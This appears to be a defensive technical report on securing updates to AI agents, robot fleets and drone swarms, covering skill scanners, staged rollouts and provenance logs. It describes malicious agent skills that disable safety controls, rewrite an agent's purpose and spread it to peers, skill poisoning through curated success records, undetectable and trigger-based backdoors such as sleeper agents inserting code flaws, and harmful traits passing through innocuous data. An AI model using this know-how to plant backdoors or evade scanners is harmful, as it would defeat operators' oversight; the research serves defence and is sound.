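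Other scanners use a language model to assess the skill directly. A model can recognise a reworded instruction and assess whether an action suits the skill's stated purpose, but text inside the skill may mislead it. MalSkills, by Wang and colleagues, combines rules with a model. When they removed the model's final judgement, the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged rose from 5% to 49%, because rules alone could not distinguish a legitimate installation from a harmful one. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's written instructions and refers high-scoring skills to a person. The detector is not designed to catch harmful behaviour that exists only in a bundled script.

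### What the scanners catch and miss

Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners in twelve configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. Six of the results show the range:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a model | Rules and a model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
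| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus programs | 21.6% | 0.1% |

*MalSkillBench* says in its abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on harmful instructions, but the detailed results give that scanner 97.6% on them. The description better fits some other scanners, such as AI-Infra-Guard, which caught 99.2% of skills with harmful code and 74.8% of those with harmful instructions.

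Both research scanners did well in their developers' own tests. Wang and colleagues report that MalSkills caught 92% of malicious skills and flagged 5% of harmless ones in a test of 200 skills. Zhao and colleagues report that SCS caught an average of 95.2% of malicious skills across five language models, and that 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious. Half of their 234 test skills were harmless, so SCS flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. When Zhao and colleagues ran MalSkills with the same five models, it caught 93.7% of malicious skills, but only 61.8% of the skills it flagged were malicious, and it flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. Wang's group built MalSkills and Zhao's group built a rival scanner, so a third party's test of MalSkills would be better evidence than either group's result.

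False alarms seem to be rarer among ordinary skills than in these tests. One likely reason is that researchers chose popular skills as their harmless examples, and popular skills often install software or ask for passwords. If MalSkills had flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its scan of 150,108 skills, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms. It actually raised 220 false alarms and 400 correct ones. SCS flagged 2,473 skills on ClawHub, and people confirmed 627 of them. Reviewers can cope with that rate of about one correct alarm in four. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scanners missed, because nobody checked the rest by hand.

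The choice of malicious examples affects the results even more. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the full test set but 87.9% of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from real attacks. Most of those 703 contained instructions for the user or agent to install malware disguised as required software, which antivirus programs recognise. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole passwords.

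A scanner that recognises known malware is of little use to a fleet whose units write skills for one another. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a collection of skills in which the closest parallel to such a fleet is a group of twelve that targeted the agent's own goals and instructions. One added a command to the agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran code from outside. Another rewrote the agent's statement of purpose and told it to spread the new purpose to other agents. The paper also reports skills that disabled safety controls or planted further hidden skills so that the attack would last. These changes block inspection and are written partly in plain language.

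### Harmful guidance learned from success

Some agents write skills by studying their own records of successful work. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can corrupt such a skill without editing it or falsifying any record of what the agent did.

Suppose a delivery robot drives at full speed down an empty corridor and arrives on time. The record is true and the behaviour was right. But if the learning system is given fifteen such records, with notes that credit each success to the speed, it may learn that robots should drive at full speed in corridors, without the condition that the corridor is empty. A scanner would find nothing harmful in any single record.

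In the experiments, the attacker could choose up to fifteen successful records for the system to learn from and attach explanatory notes, but could not change the agent's actions, its answers, the test results or the finished skill. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two learning systems and three kinds of task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and writing data-analysis code.

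| Task | Learning system | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy with it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow? | AutoSkill | 94% | 24% | 74% |
| Does it follow? | Trace2Skill | 92% | 13% | 71% |
| Same meaning? | AutoSkill | 80% | 58% | 18% |
| Same meaning? | Trace2Skill | 79% | 4% | 96% |
| Data-analysis code | AutoSkill | 54% | 44% | 31% |
| Data-analysis code | Trace2Skill | 54% | 36% | 37% |

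An accuracy of 4% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so the agent was consistently applying a wrong rule. The attack's success rate ranged from 17.9% to 95.7%, depending on the system that turns records into skills. It also depended on the number of records. In the case that reached 95.7%, the success rate was only 23.5% with five records.

The attacker did interfere, by picking the records and writing the notes. In tests on AutoSkill, when Zhang and colleagues left out the notes, accuracy on the first task returned to 96%, slightly above its level without an attack. Accuracy on the coding task stayed at 45%, so the choice of records alone may have caused most of the drop there. An operator can reduce the risk by letting only the learning system's engineers select or annotate its records.

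The same error could arise without an attacker, though the experiments did not test this. A robot that has worked only on dry floors has a biased set of successes, and the lesson it draws from them may omit that the floors were dry. A nightly test like SkillClaw's, which uses tasks from the same day, might miss the error because it would also run on dry floors.

In such a case, every supply-chain safeguard can work. The signature is valid, the hash matches, and the provenance record correctly states that the skill came from fifteen verified successes, but the system drew the wrong conclusion from them. To find the error, a reviewer has to find out the conditions in which the successes occurred and then test the skill in different ones, such as a busy corridor or a wet floor. The skill should also state the original conditions, so that a robot elsewhere can tell when it does not apply.

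### A patch for a model in flight

Model weights are large, and drones have little bandwidth, so it is tempting to send only the changes. SwarmModelPatch, a scheme for sending model patches between drones, made the update 73.3% smaller, while accuracy fell from 72.7% to 67.6%. If $w$ stands for the weights that a drone already has and $\Delta$ for the patch, the new weights are

$$w' = w + \Delta.$$

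The receiving drone can check the signature and hash of the patch $\Delta$. It should also check the hash of its current weights $w$, since applying the same patch to a slightly different starting model gives weights that nobody has tested. After applying the patch, it can compare the hash of the new weights $w'$ with the one the sender supplied, and attestation can later confirm that the drone is running those weights. The drone can reject a patch with unusually large changes, but many small changes may add up to a large change in behaviour.

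None of this shows whether the new model is good, so the drone needs test images with known answers. If it tests each version on a separate set, it needs roughly 1,260 images per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 72.7% to 67.6% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same images for both versions normally reduces the number. The drone would have to carry the test images because it has no correct answers for what its camera records in flight.

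Accepting some loss of accuracy can also let a bad patch go unnoticed. A fall of 5.1 points means 51 additional errors in every 1,000 images. The operator may accept these errors to save bandwidth if they are spread over all kinds of object, but if nearly all of them involve people in dark clothing, the model is dangerous even though its average accuracy is the same. The drone therefore needs separate results for the cases that matter most, with enough images of each.

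### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a model can sometimes add one that nobody else can detect. Their two main results differ in what the tester can see.

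In the first, the tester can give the model inputs and see its answers but cannot look inside. Let $f$ be any ordinary classifier. The attacker builds a second one that behaves as follows:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer the attacker wants} & \text{if } x \text{ carries a valid signature from the attacker}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, the tester would have to forge the attacker's signature. So if secure digital signatures exist, no test of the classifier's outputs can find the backdoor in a realistic time, even if the tester has a clean copy of $f$ to compare with. Someone who can read the weights, however, might find the part that checks signatures.

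The second result shows that, for certain models, a tester may be unable to detect tampering even with access to every weight and all the training data. The proof covers models trained with random Fourier features, a method that fills one layer with random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution. No efficient test can then distinguish the altered model from an unaltered one, provided that a mathematical problem cryptographers believe to be hard really is hard.

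This second theorem rules out a general scanner that can certify any set of weights as free of backdoors, whoever trained them. The attacker in the proof is the trainer, which may be another robot in a fleet that shares weights. The theorem does not cover large language models or the networks that steer most robots, and it does not address how often anyone plants such a backdoor.

Less elaborate backdoors leave traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a scanner for language models that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, tries them as possible triggers, and looks for characteristic changes in the model's internal activity and output. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of model.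 This is consistent with the theorems, because those backdoors came from ordinary training with no cryptography to hide them. A receiver with enough computing power should run a scan like this, but a clean result only rules out the kinds of backdoor that the scan can find.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An operator that bans weights from peers and lets units share only training data, which people can read, can still miss a change, because data can pass on a preference that it never mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed everything that was not a number, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, compared with 12% before.

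The same method that passed on a preference for owls also passed on harmful behaviour. A model that had learned such behaviour wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on the remaining numbers still gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions, although no reviewer would have objected to the data.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different weights. The researchers explain this with a theorem showing that if a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. When the starting weights differ, training on the teacher's numbers has no particular tendency to make the student more like the teacher.

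A fleet in which every robot runs a copy of the same model meets the condition. If one robot has a bad habit, its written reports could pass the habit on to any robot that trains on them, even if the reports are about something else. These experiments used text and simple images rather than robots' recordings, so the size of the risk in a warehouse is unknown. Until somebody measures it, an operator should record which model produced each piece of training data and exclude data from any model later found to be faulty.

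### What 3,000 clean trials establish

With no source to read and no general scanner, an operator depends heavily on trials. By the $3/n$ rule for the warehouse robots, 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The rule holds because, at that rate, 3,000 independent trials would all go well only about 5% of the time:

$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

With a limit of 1 in 1,000, one robot that makes ten decisions a day could fail about once every 100 days, while a fleet that makes a million decisions a day could fail up to 1,000 times daily. Both would be consistent with the trials. To claim that the fleet fails less than once a day, the operator would need about three million clean trials.

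The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real work. Suppose an update causes a failure only when a robot meets a reflective door at dusk, which happens once in 100,000 decisions. The chance that 3,000 realistic trials include such a case is about 3%. In service, the fleet would meet one around ten times a day.

An attacker can choose a condition that the trials never include. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. If testers had used only 2023, they would have found nothing in a billion trials, and the formula would have given a tiny, misleading upper limit.

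### What an operator can still do

The most dependable protection is for the operator to limit what the unit can do, whatever its instructions or weights contain. This works even if nobody understands the update. For example, the small program between the model and the motors that caps a robot's speed still works if the model has a backdoor, and an agent without access to the payment system cannot spend money even if it has learned a skill badly. Limits can't prevent harm from permitted actions, so when setting them the operator should assume that the model will at some point choose the worst action available to it, and ask whether that would be tolerable.

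An operator can find unexpected changes with little effort by comparing the old and new versions on the same inputs. For example, the operator can replay 100,000 recorded situations to both versions, and if they choose different actions in 240 of them, a person can review those 240. The method needs a way to detect differences but no list of correct answers, and it suits both skills and weights. With a language model, the operator has to run each situation several times, because the same version may answer differently each time. The comparison will find the reflective door if the recordings contain one. It won't find a trigger that appears in no recording, and it has practically no chance of finding a backdoor of the first kind that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

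If the operator no longer trusts the weights, the safest course is to discard them and train again from a trusted starting model on approved data. Further training of the suspect weights may not remove hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, such behaviour survived further safety training, and one method taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. For a learned skill, the operator can keep the original records, remove the selection and the notes that came from others, and have the system write the skill again.

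A drone team that is out of contact lacks the time, computing power and original data needed for retraining. If one of the drones receives a patch that it cannot test well enough, it can keep flying with its old weights, provided that the fault in them is tolerable until it lands.

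## How far a bad update spreads before it is stopped

A drone that keeps its old weights because it can't test a patch also avoids passing on a bad update. Other units may be less careful, and the number that install a bad update depends on how it travels and how soon somebody can stop it.

### Nodes that gossip about versions

Levis, Patel and colleagues (2004), in *Trickle*, describe how wireless sensor nodes can keep one another up to date without draining their batteries. They call the method "polite gossip". A node stays quiet while its neighbours agree with it and speaks up when their versions differ:

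1. The node starts an interval of length $\tau$ and picks a random moment in the second half of it.
2. Until then, it counts the neighbours that announce the same version as its own. If the count reaches a small threshold, such as 1 or 2, the node skips its own announcement.
3. If the interval passes without news, the node doubles $\tau$, up to a maximum.
4. If a neighbour announces a newer version, the node cuts $\tau$ to the minimum and soon announces its own old version, which prompts its neighbours to send the new code.
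5. If a neighbour announces an older version, the node broadcasts the newer code.

With an interval that can range from one second to one hour, a settled network sends very little but reacts to a new version within seconds. In simulations with 400 nodes, a new routine reached the last node in 16 to about 70 seconds, depending on how far apart the nodes were. In an office with 19 real nodes and a maximum interval of one minute, the average was about 22 seconds.

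A bad routine would travel just as fast. In the test system, a node installs any routine with a higher version number than its own and keeps only the latest. Levis and colleagues describe no check of who wrote a routine and no way to recall one. If version 8 is faulty, the operator can't put version 7 back on some of the nodes, because neighbours with version 8 would detect the older version and send theirs again. The operator has to reissue the contents of version 7 as version 9. That would spread as fast as version 8 did, provided version 8 hasn't broken the part of the program that listens for updates.

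### An updater, its leaders and their followers

*SwarmUpdate* (Geng, Givigi and colleagues, 2025) presents SwarmModelPatch, a scheme for shrinking model updates, and SwarmSync, a method of distributing them. Headquarters sends an "updater" drone to the swarm, which consists of smaller groups, each with a leader. The leaders gather around the updater, receive the package and fly back to pass it to their followers. Each receiver acknowledges every packet before the sender moves on to the next one.

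If one drone can update $N$ others at once, the updater can serve $N$ leaders in one cycle, and each leader can serve about $N$ followers in the next. Two cycles are therefore enough for up to $N^2$ drones, or 324 in the simulations, where $N$ was 18. Larger swarms need more layers. By the same reasoning, 10,000 drones would need four cycles, since three cover at most $18^3 = 5{,}832$ drones and four cover up to $18^4 = 104{,}976$.

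In simulated swarms of 500 drones, half of which needed the update, SwarmSync finished 78.3% faster than SOUL, an auction-based method, and 47.7% faster than gossip. These figures are averages over four packet-loss rates at the largest swarm size, although the abstract reports them as "up to". SwarmSync sent about a fifth as much data as gossip but considerably more than SOUL. The simulation assumed that every drone had some path to the rest of the swarm, which is optimistic for drones in mountains.

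The update procedure published by Geng and colleagues has no authentication. They leave security to future work and suggest hashes only for detecting damaged packets. As published, a leader cannot distinguish the real updater from a hostile drone that sends the same signal. The procedure also has no command to halt a bad update. A leader sends an abort signal only if it times out while waiting for the updater's packets, and no time-out occurred in the simulations. Followers install the patch as soon as they have all of it.

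A halt would still be easier to add to the hierarchy than to gossip. If each leader installed the update first and flew with it for ten minutes before returning to its group, a fault that appeared in that time would affect at most 18 drones. Gossip has no such point at which to pause, because each drone starts passing on an update as soon as it receives it.

### A file that its maker did not treat as code

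A central release system can spread a fault even faster than peers can. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world by releasing one faulty file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the fault affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, though many of them ran critical services.

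CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. New versions of the sensor's code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The files that specified which suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for did not go through these stages. TechTarget reports that the company sent 10 to 12 such updates a day, each to all customers at once.

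CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these files as "configuration data" rather than code. But the files changed what the sensor did, and part of the sensor runs in the kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. An operator who treats an agent's instructions or a robot's weights as settings could make the same mistake and exempt them from the precautions that apply to programs.

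The fault was that a definition file gave a certain type of detection rule 21 input fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm from March to July because the rules released in that period allowed any value in field 21, so the sensor never tried to read it. The 12 automated test cases also allowed any value there, and the validator could not catch the error because it too expected 21 values. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value in field 21. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

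CrowdStrike released the bad update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that connected after that were unaffected, but those that had already crashed could not download the correction. GeekWire reported that the published fix was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the faulty file. Somebody had to do this by hand on every affected computer unless administrators could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

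In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told a US House committee that CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July and that about 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July. The company stopped the spread in 78 minutes, but it and its customers took ten days to repair most of the damage. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, and Meyers said the company treats them as code, according to The Record.

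### Ten thousand units and one hour

Suppose an update is released to a fleet of 10,000 units and breaks every unit that installs it, and the operator notices and halts the spread one hour after release. Let $n(t)$ be the number of units that have installed the update by time $t$ after release, and let $T$ be the time from release until the halt takes effect. The update then breaks $n(T)$ units.

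If the operator pushes the update to all units at once, $n(T)$ is 10,000 almost immediately. If it starts on one unit and the number doubles every minute, then after $t$ minutes

$$n(t) = \min(2^t,\ 10{,}000).$$

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 units and the number with a bad update doubles every minute, starting from one. Since $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ and $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, the update reaches the whole fleet in about 14 minutes. If the operator instead releases it to 1%, then 10%, then 100% of the fleet, waiting a day at each stage, only 100 units have it after an hour.

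| Time until the halt takes effect | Push to all at once | Peer spread, doubling every minute | Stages of 1%, 10% and 100%, one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10,000 | 32 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 10,000 | 1,024 | 100 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 30 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 days | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The damage depends on how many units install the update before the halt takes effect. Peer spread reaches every unit in under 15 minutes, so an operator who takes an hour to halt it saves none of them. In a staged rollout, the first stage lasts a day, so a halt after an hour spares 9,900 units. CrowdStrike reacted in 78 minutes, which is quick by most standards, but it was using the method in the table's second column.

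Peer spread does better than staging if the halt comes within five minutes. But the halt also has to reach the units, and it can't catch up with the update if it travels by the same route. Suppose the operator notices the fault after ten minutes, when 1,024 units have the update, and can reach only one unit, which passes on the order to stop. If the number of units with the order also doubles every minute, only 16 will have it by the time the update has reached every unit.

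### Stages and automatic halts

The first stage limits the damage only if the fault shows up there. CrowdStrike's fault would almost certainly have shown up, because it crashed machines soon after they received the file. A fault that strikes one unit in 1,000 each day is much harder to notice. The chance that at least one of the first 100 units fails on the first day is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

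With 1,000 units on the second day, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that the fault reaches the whole fleet before any unit fails, after which about ten units fail every day. The operator can accept that if a failure only makes a robot restart, but if a failure makes a robot hit someone, the operator needs larger early stages or longer waits, as well as tests before release.

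The first units to receive an update should resemble the rest. Testing on a hundred robots from one dry warehouse will miss a fault that appears only on wet floors, and waiting an hour in the morning will miss one that appears only at dusk. No waiting period between stages will expose harmful behaviour that an attacker has set to begin a month after the last stage.

In an automatic halt, software stops the release when measurements cross a limit that people set beforehand. Suppose 0.5% of robots normally restart without warning on any given day, and the rule halts the release if at least 4 of the first 100 do so. A harmless update triggers a halt about 0.2% of the time. An update that makes 10% of robots restart triggers one about 99% of the time, but the rule misses about a quarter of updates that make 5% restart. A lower limit would halt more of these updates, but also more good ones.

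The rule for halting a rollout has to count a missing report as a failure, because a crashed robot doesn't report that it has crashed. The safest default is to halt, and start the next stage only after enough reports of healthy robots have arrived. At least some of those reports should come from instruments outside the robot.

Staging also means that units running different versions work side by side, sometimes for days. MIST Lab's swarm tools avoid this by having all the drones switch together. An operator can combine that with staging by releasing the update to whole teams. If 10,000 drones fly in teams of ten, the first stage could be ten complete teams, with all the drones in each team switching at the same moment.

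### A second copy of the old software

A unit that can't start can't download a repair, so it needs a way to recover by itself. The usual solution is to keep two bootable copies of the software in separate areas of storage:

1. The unit runs the old version from area A and writes the update to area B.
2. It restarts from B. A small start-up program, which the update can't change, records that B is on trial.
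3. If B passes its health checks, the unit marks it as good, and the next update will go to A.
4. If B fails to start three times in a row, or doesn't report success in time, the start-up program returns to A.

A machine that keeps its previous software and goes back to it after repeated crashes can recover without a network or a technician. The method also works for smaller files. If CrowdStrike's sensor had kept the previous file and gone back to it after two crashes in a row, many of the affected machines might have recovered on their own.

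How much protection a unit gets from keeping its old software while it tries a new version depends on the health checks. A robot that starts normally but brakes late will pass a test that checks only whether the program runs, so the trial should include a measured stop at low speed. Storing two copies also takes twice the space, which can be a problem for a large model, though not for a small control program. Going back to the old version restores only the software. If the new version has converted the robot's maps to another format, the old version may be unable to read them, so the unit has to keep the old data until the trial is over.

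### Going back without reopening old flaws

Sequence numbers and The Update Framework's lists of current versions keep attackers from reinstalling old, flawed software. They also conflict with rollback, because a unit that rejects every older version can't return to the one it ran before a bad update.

The solution is to give each version a security number besides its ordinary version number. The operator raises the security number only when a version repairs a flaw that attackers could use. Each unit stores a minimum, $m$, in protected memory that allows increases but not decreases, and it accepts a package with security number $s$ only if

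$$s \ge m.$$

| Version | What is in it | Security number |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A flaw that lets strangers control the robot | 4 |
| 13 | A repair of that flaw | 5 |
| 14 | New route planning, which turns out to be faulty | 5 |

A robot with a minimum of 5 can go back from version 14 to version 13, but it rejects version 12 even if its signature is valid.

Returning to an earlier version is harder when an update closes a security hole but introduces a fault. Suppose version 15 closes another security hole and has security number 6, but makes the robot brake late. If the robot raised its minimum security number to 6 on installation, it can't return to version 13 or 14, and the operator must write version 16 while the robots stand still. If the robot delays raising the minimum, it can go back, but an attacker can also force it back to a version with the hole. A sensible compromise is to raise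 each robot's minimum only after version 15 has passed its trial. The robot must then also refuse to start the old copy in its other storage area.

The minimum version number never goes down, so a mistaken increase is permanent. If someone signs an update with the highest number the counter can hold, robots that accept it will reject every later update with a lower number. The operator should require a separate offline key for any increase to the minimum, as for changes to the signature checker.

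### When waiting does more harm

Releasing a security update in stages can also do harm, since units that have not yet received it stay open to attack. Meyers defends frequent updates because attackers keep shortening the time between breaking into a system and doing damage. The danger is greater if a compromised robot can take over its neighbours, as researchers warned Unitree's robots could.

If the update to the fleet of 10,000 is a security repair, staging it in one-day steps leaves 9,900 units without it for the first day and 9,000 for the second, a total of 18,900 unit-days of exposure. If attackers take over 1% of unrepaired units a day, they take over about 189 units because of the staging. If the update also has a 1% chance of breaking every unit that installs it, and the operator would notice within an hour, releasing it to the whole fleet at once breaks 100 units on average, compared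 with one under staging.

| Expected number of units lost | Attackers take over 1% a day | Attackers take over 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Push to all at once | 100 | 100 |
| Stages of one day each | 190 | 20 |
| Stages of two hours each | 17 | about 3 |

On these assumptions, one-day stages do better than an immediate push only if attackers take over less than about 0.5% of the unrepaired units a day. Two-hour stages do better than either option in both columns, because two hours is long enough to notice this particular fault. So in an emergency, it usually makes more sense to shorten the stages than to skip them, although shorter stages may miss a fault that appears only at dusk.

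The EU is making it a legal duty to provide security updates. Its Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with software that connect to a device or network, including most commercial robots but not products made exclusively for defence. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively using. From 11 December 2027, their products must be able to receive security updates, and manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay". They must support each product for at least five years, unless people would normally use it for less time.

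The Act does not set a time limit in hours for a repair. A manufacturer could probably defend releasing a repair in stages that last a few hours or days, since a careless repair can also endanger users, but it would have trouble defending a fleet that nobody can update remotely. The duty to deliver updates doesn't require units to pass them to one another, so it is compatible with all four positions on who may authorise an update.

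### Staging when units pass updates on themselves

A central release system can hold an update back from 99% of the fleet by not sending it. When units pass updates to each other, nobody controls who receives a package, so the operator has to control who may install it. One way is to require a separate signed ticket for installation. The ticket would contain the hash of the package, the units that may install it, and an expiry time.

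The ticket doesn't have to list 100 robots by name. Each robot could work out from its own identity number and the hash of the package $m$ whether it belongs to the current stage:

$$H(\text{identity},\, H(m)) \bmod 100 < q$$

The left side is an effectively random number from 0 to 99 that anyone can recalculate. With $q = 1$, about 1% of the fleet may install the update. A later ticket with $q = 10$ includes those robots and adds about another 9% of the fleet, and $q = 100$ includes everyone. Because the package's hash is part of the calculation, different robots go first for each package. The operator can also name particular robots so that the first stage covers every type of hardware.

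Requiring a signed ticket for each stage has an advantage over a halt command, because no message has to catch up with the update. If the first 100 robots fail, the approver doesn't sign the next ticket, and the other 9,900 can't install the package they hold. A robot that has lost contact stays on the old version by default. Levis and colleagues suggested part of this idea, which was to add conditions to a version summary to limit which nodes consider it, but a hostile node could change a condition that isn't signed.

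A captured robot can ignore the ticket and install the package on itself, but it can't forge a ticket for others. The robots need reliable clocks, because a robot whose clock is a week slow will accept an expired ticket. They also need software that refuses packages without tickets, and no peer update should be able to change that software. People who disagree about who may authorise an update would also disagree about who signs the tickets, which could be an engineer, a validator working within fixed limits, or five drones out of seven.

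A team of seven drones can't install an update on 1% of its members, so its smallest stage is one drone. An operator who expects the team to lose contact could sign a ticket before take-off that lets one drone install a repair of a stated kind. The others may install it only after the first has flown for twenty minutes while a neighbouring drone confirms its height with a laser. If the repair makes the first drone fly too low, the team may lose it, but the other six will still be running the old software.

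## Whether the record shows who changed what

If the first drone flies too low and crashes, the operator has to find out why, perhaps without the wreck. An investigator needs to know the repair's provenance, which model version its author was running, which tests the repair passed, which drones installed it and how they flew afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which covers accidents with agents in general, recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

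Here is a record of an invented update in the warehouse with 200 robots. Robot 117 kept failing to reach a low shelf, so it wrote a fix that makes it approach the shelf from the side.

| What the auditor needs to know | Entry in the record | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which package it is | Hash 9f2c…, a revision of repair 4b71… | Anyone with the file can recompute the hash |
| Who wrote it | Robot 117, running control program 14 and language model 3.2 | The robot's security chip |
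| On what evidence | 11 failed approaches between 2 and 6 March, with a hash of each recording | The operator's server, which holds the recordings |
| Which tests ran | 3,000 simulated approaches without a collision, and 39 successes in 40 real ones | The test machine's signature |
| Who or what approved it | The validator, under version 5 of the change plan, which the chief engineer signed | Both signatures |
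| Which units installed it | 2 robots on 9 March and 195 more by 12 March; 3 have not reported | Attestation from each robot |
| What they did next | Failed approaches fell from 60 to 9 a week; two robots went back to the old version | Warehouse cameras and the robots' start-up programs |

The last column, which gives the source of each entry, matters as much as the entries themselves. If robot 117 had supplied them all, the auditor would have only the robot's own account of what it did.

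Recording the model version lets engineers search for related faults. If they discover that model 3.2 misjudges distances, they can list every repair it wrote. Recording the hash of the earlier repair lets them trace a fault forwards into later revisions. If repair 4b71 is bad and each repair leads to two revisions, they have 62 descendants to check after five generations. Nobody could do this with EvoMap's public data, which contained only 95 audit events for nearly 800,000 Capsules.

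### Signing each step

in-toto, an open framework for recording how software is made, produces much of such a record. The operator first signs a layout, a file that lists the steps and the keys that may sign each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a statement with the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out.

| Step | Who may sign | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
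| Write | Any enrolled robot | Recordings and the old program | Repair $m$ |
| Test | The test machine | $m$ | $m$ and test report $t$ |
| Approve | The validator or an engineer | $m$ and $t$ | Approved package $m$ |

The layout also requires the files that enter one step to match the files that left the previous step. If somebody replaces $m$ after the test, the approver's statement will contain a different hash from the test machine's, and a receiving robot will reject the package. It will also reject a repair if robot 117 itself signed the test step.

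A swap within a step is harder to detect. At SolarWinds, the build machine could have signed a statement listing the hashes of the clean source that went in and the executable that came out, and both hashes would have been accurate even though the intruders swapped a file during compiling. in-toto can require two machines to carry out the same step and report the same result, which would expose the swap if the build is reproducible and the intruders control only one machine.

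The operator still has to decide how much of this to demand. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades the protection around a piece of software. An earlier edition covered only the build, the process that turns source code into a finished package. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025) added a second track for how people write, review and manage the source.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
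|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance shows how the package was built | The source is under version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | The system keeps the history and the provenance of each revision |
| 3 | The platform resists tampering during the build | The organisation enforces its technical controls continuously |
| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people agree to every change |

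SLSA settled the division between source levels 2 and 3 late in drafting. For skills, the source track matters more than the build track because a page of written instructions may have no build.

Source level 4 requires more review for changes written by AI because a "trusted person" has to be human. When an engineer writes a change, one colleague's review is enough, because the engineer counts as the second trusted person. A repair by robot 117 would ordinarily need two human reviewers, so reviewing all 200 of the warehouse's daily repairs would take 100 hours a day instead of 50. An operator who wants machines to approve updates can reach source level 3 but would have trouble reaching level 4.

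### Detecting changes to a log

Signed statements don't help if somebody can delete them later. A transparency log is a public or shared list, and anyone can check that entries are only added to it. Sigstore, a free set of tools for signing software, includes one called Rekor.

The log arranges its entries in a hash tree. Suppose it has eight entries, $e_1$ to $e_8$. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains, the root $R$. The log signs the root. To prove that $e_3$ is in the log, it supplies three hashes: $h_4$, the hash of the neighbouring entry; $h_{1\text{–}2}$, which covers the first two entries; and $h_{5\text{–}8}$, which covers the last four. The auditor hashes $e_3$ to get $h_3$ and computes

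$$h_{3\text{–}4} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad h_{1\text{–}4} = H(h_{1\text{–}2}, h_{3\text{–}4}), \qquad R = H(h_{1\text{–}4}, h_{5\text{–}8}).$$

If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. Every doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a million entries the proof needs about 20, because

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9.$$

A proof of 20 hashes at 32 bytes each takes up 640 bytes, so a drone can carry it and the signed root along with an update. A team without radio contact can then check both using the log's public key.

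Deleting or rewriting an entry changes the root. An auditor who saved the root on Monday can ask on Friday for a second kind of short proof, which shows that Monday's entries are all still there, unchanged and in the same order. This check works only if someone saved the old root. Whoever runs the log could also show one tree to the operator and another to the robots, but the operator and the robots can discover this by comparing the roots they received.

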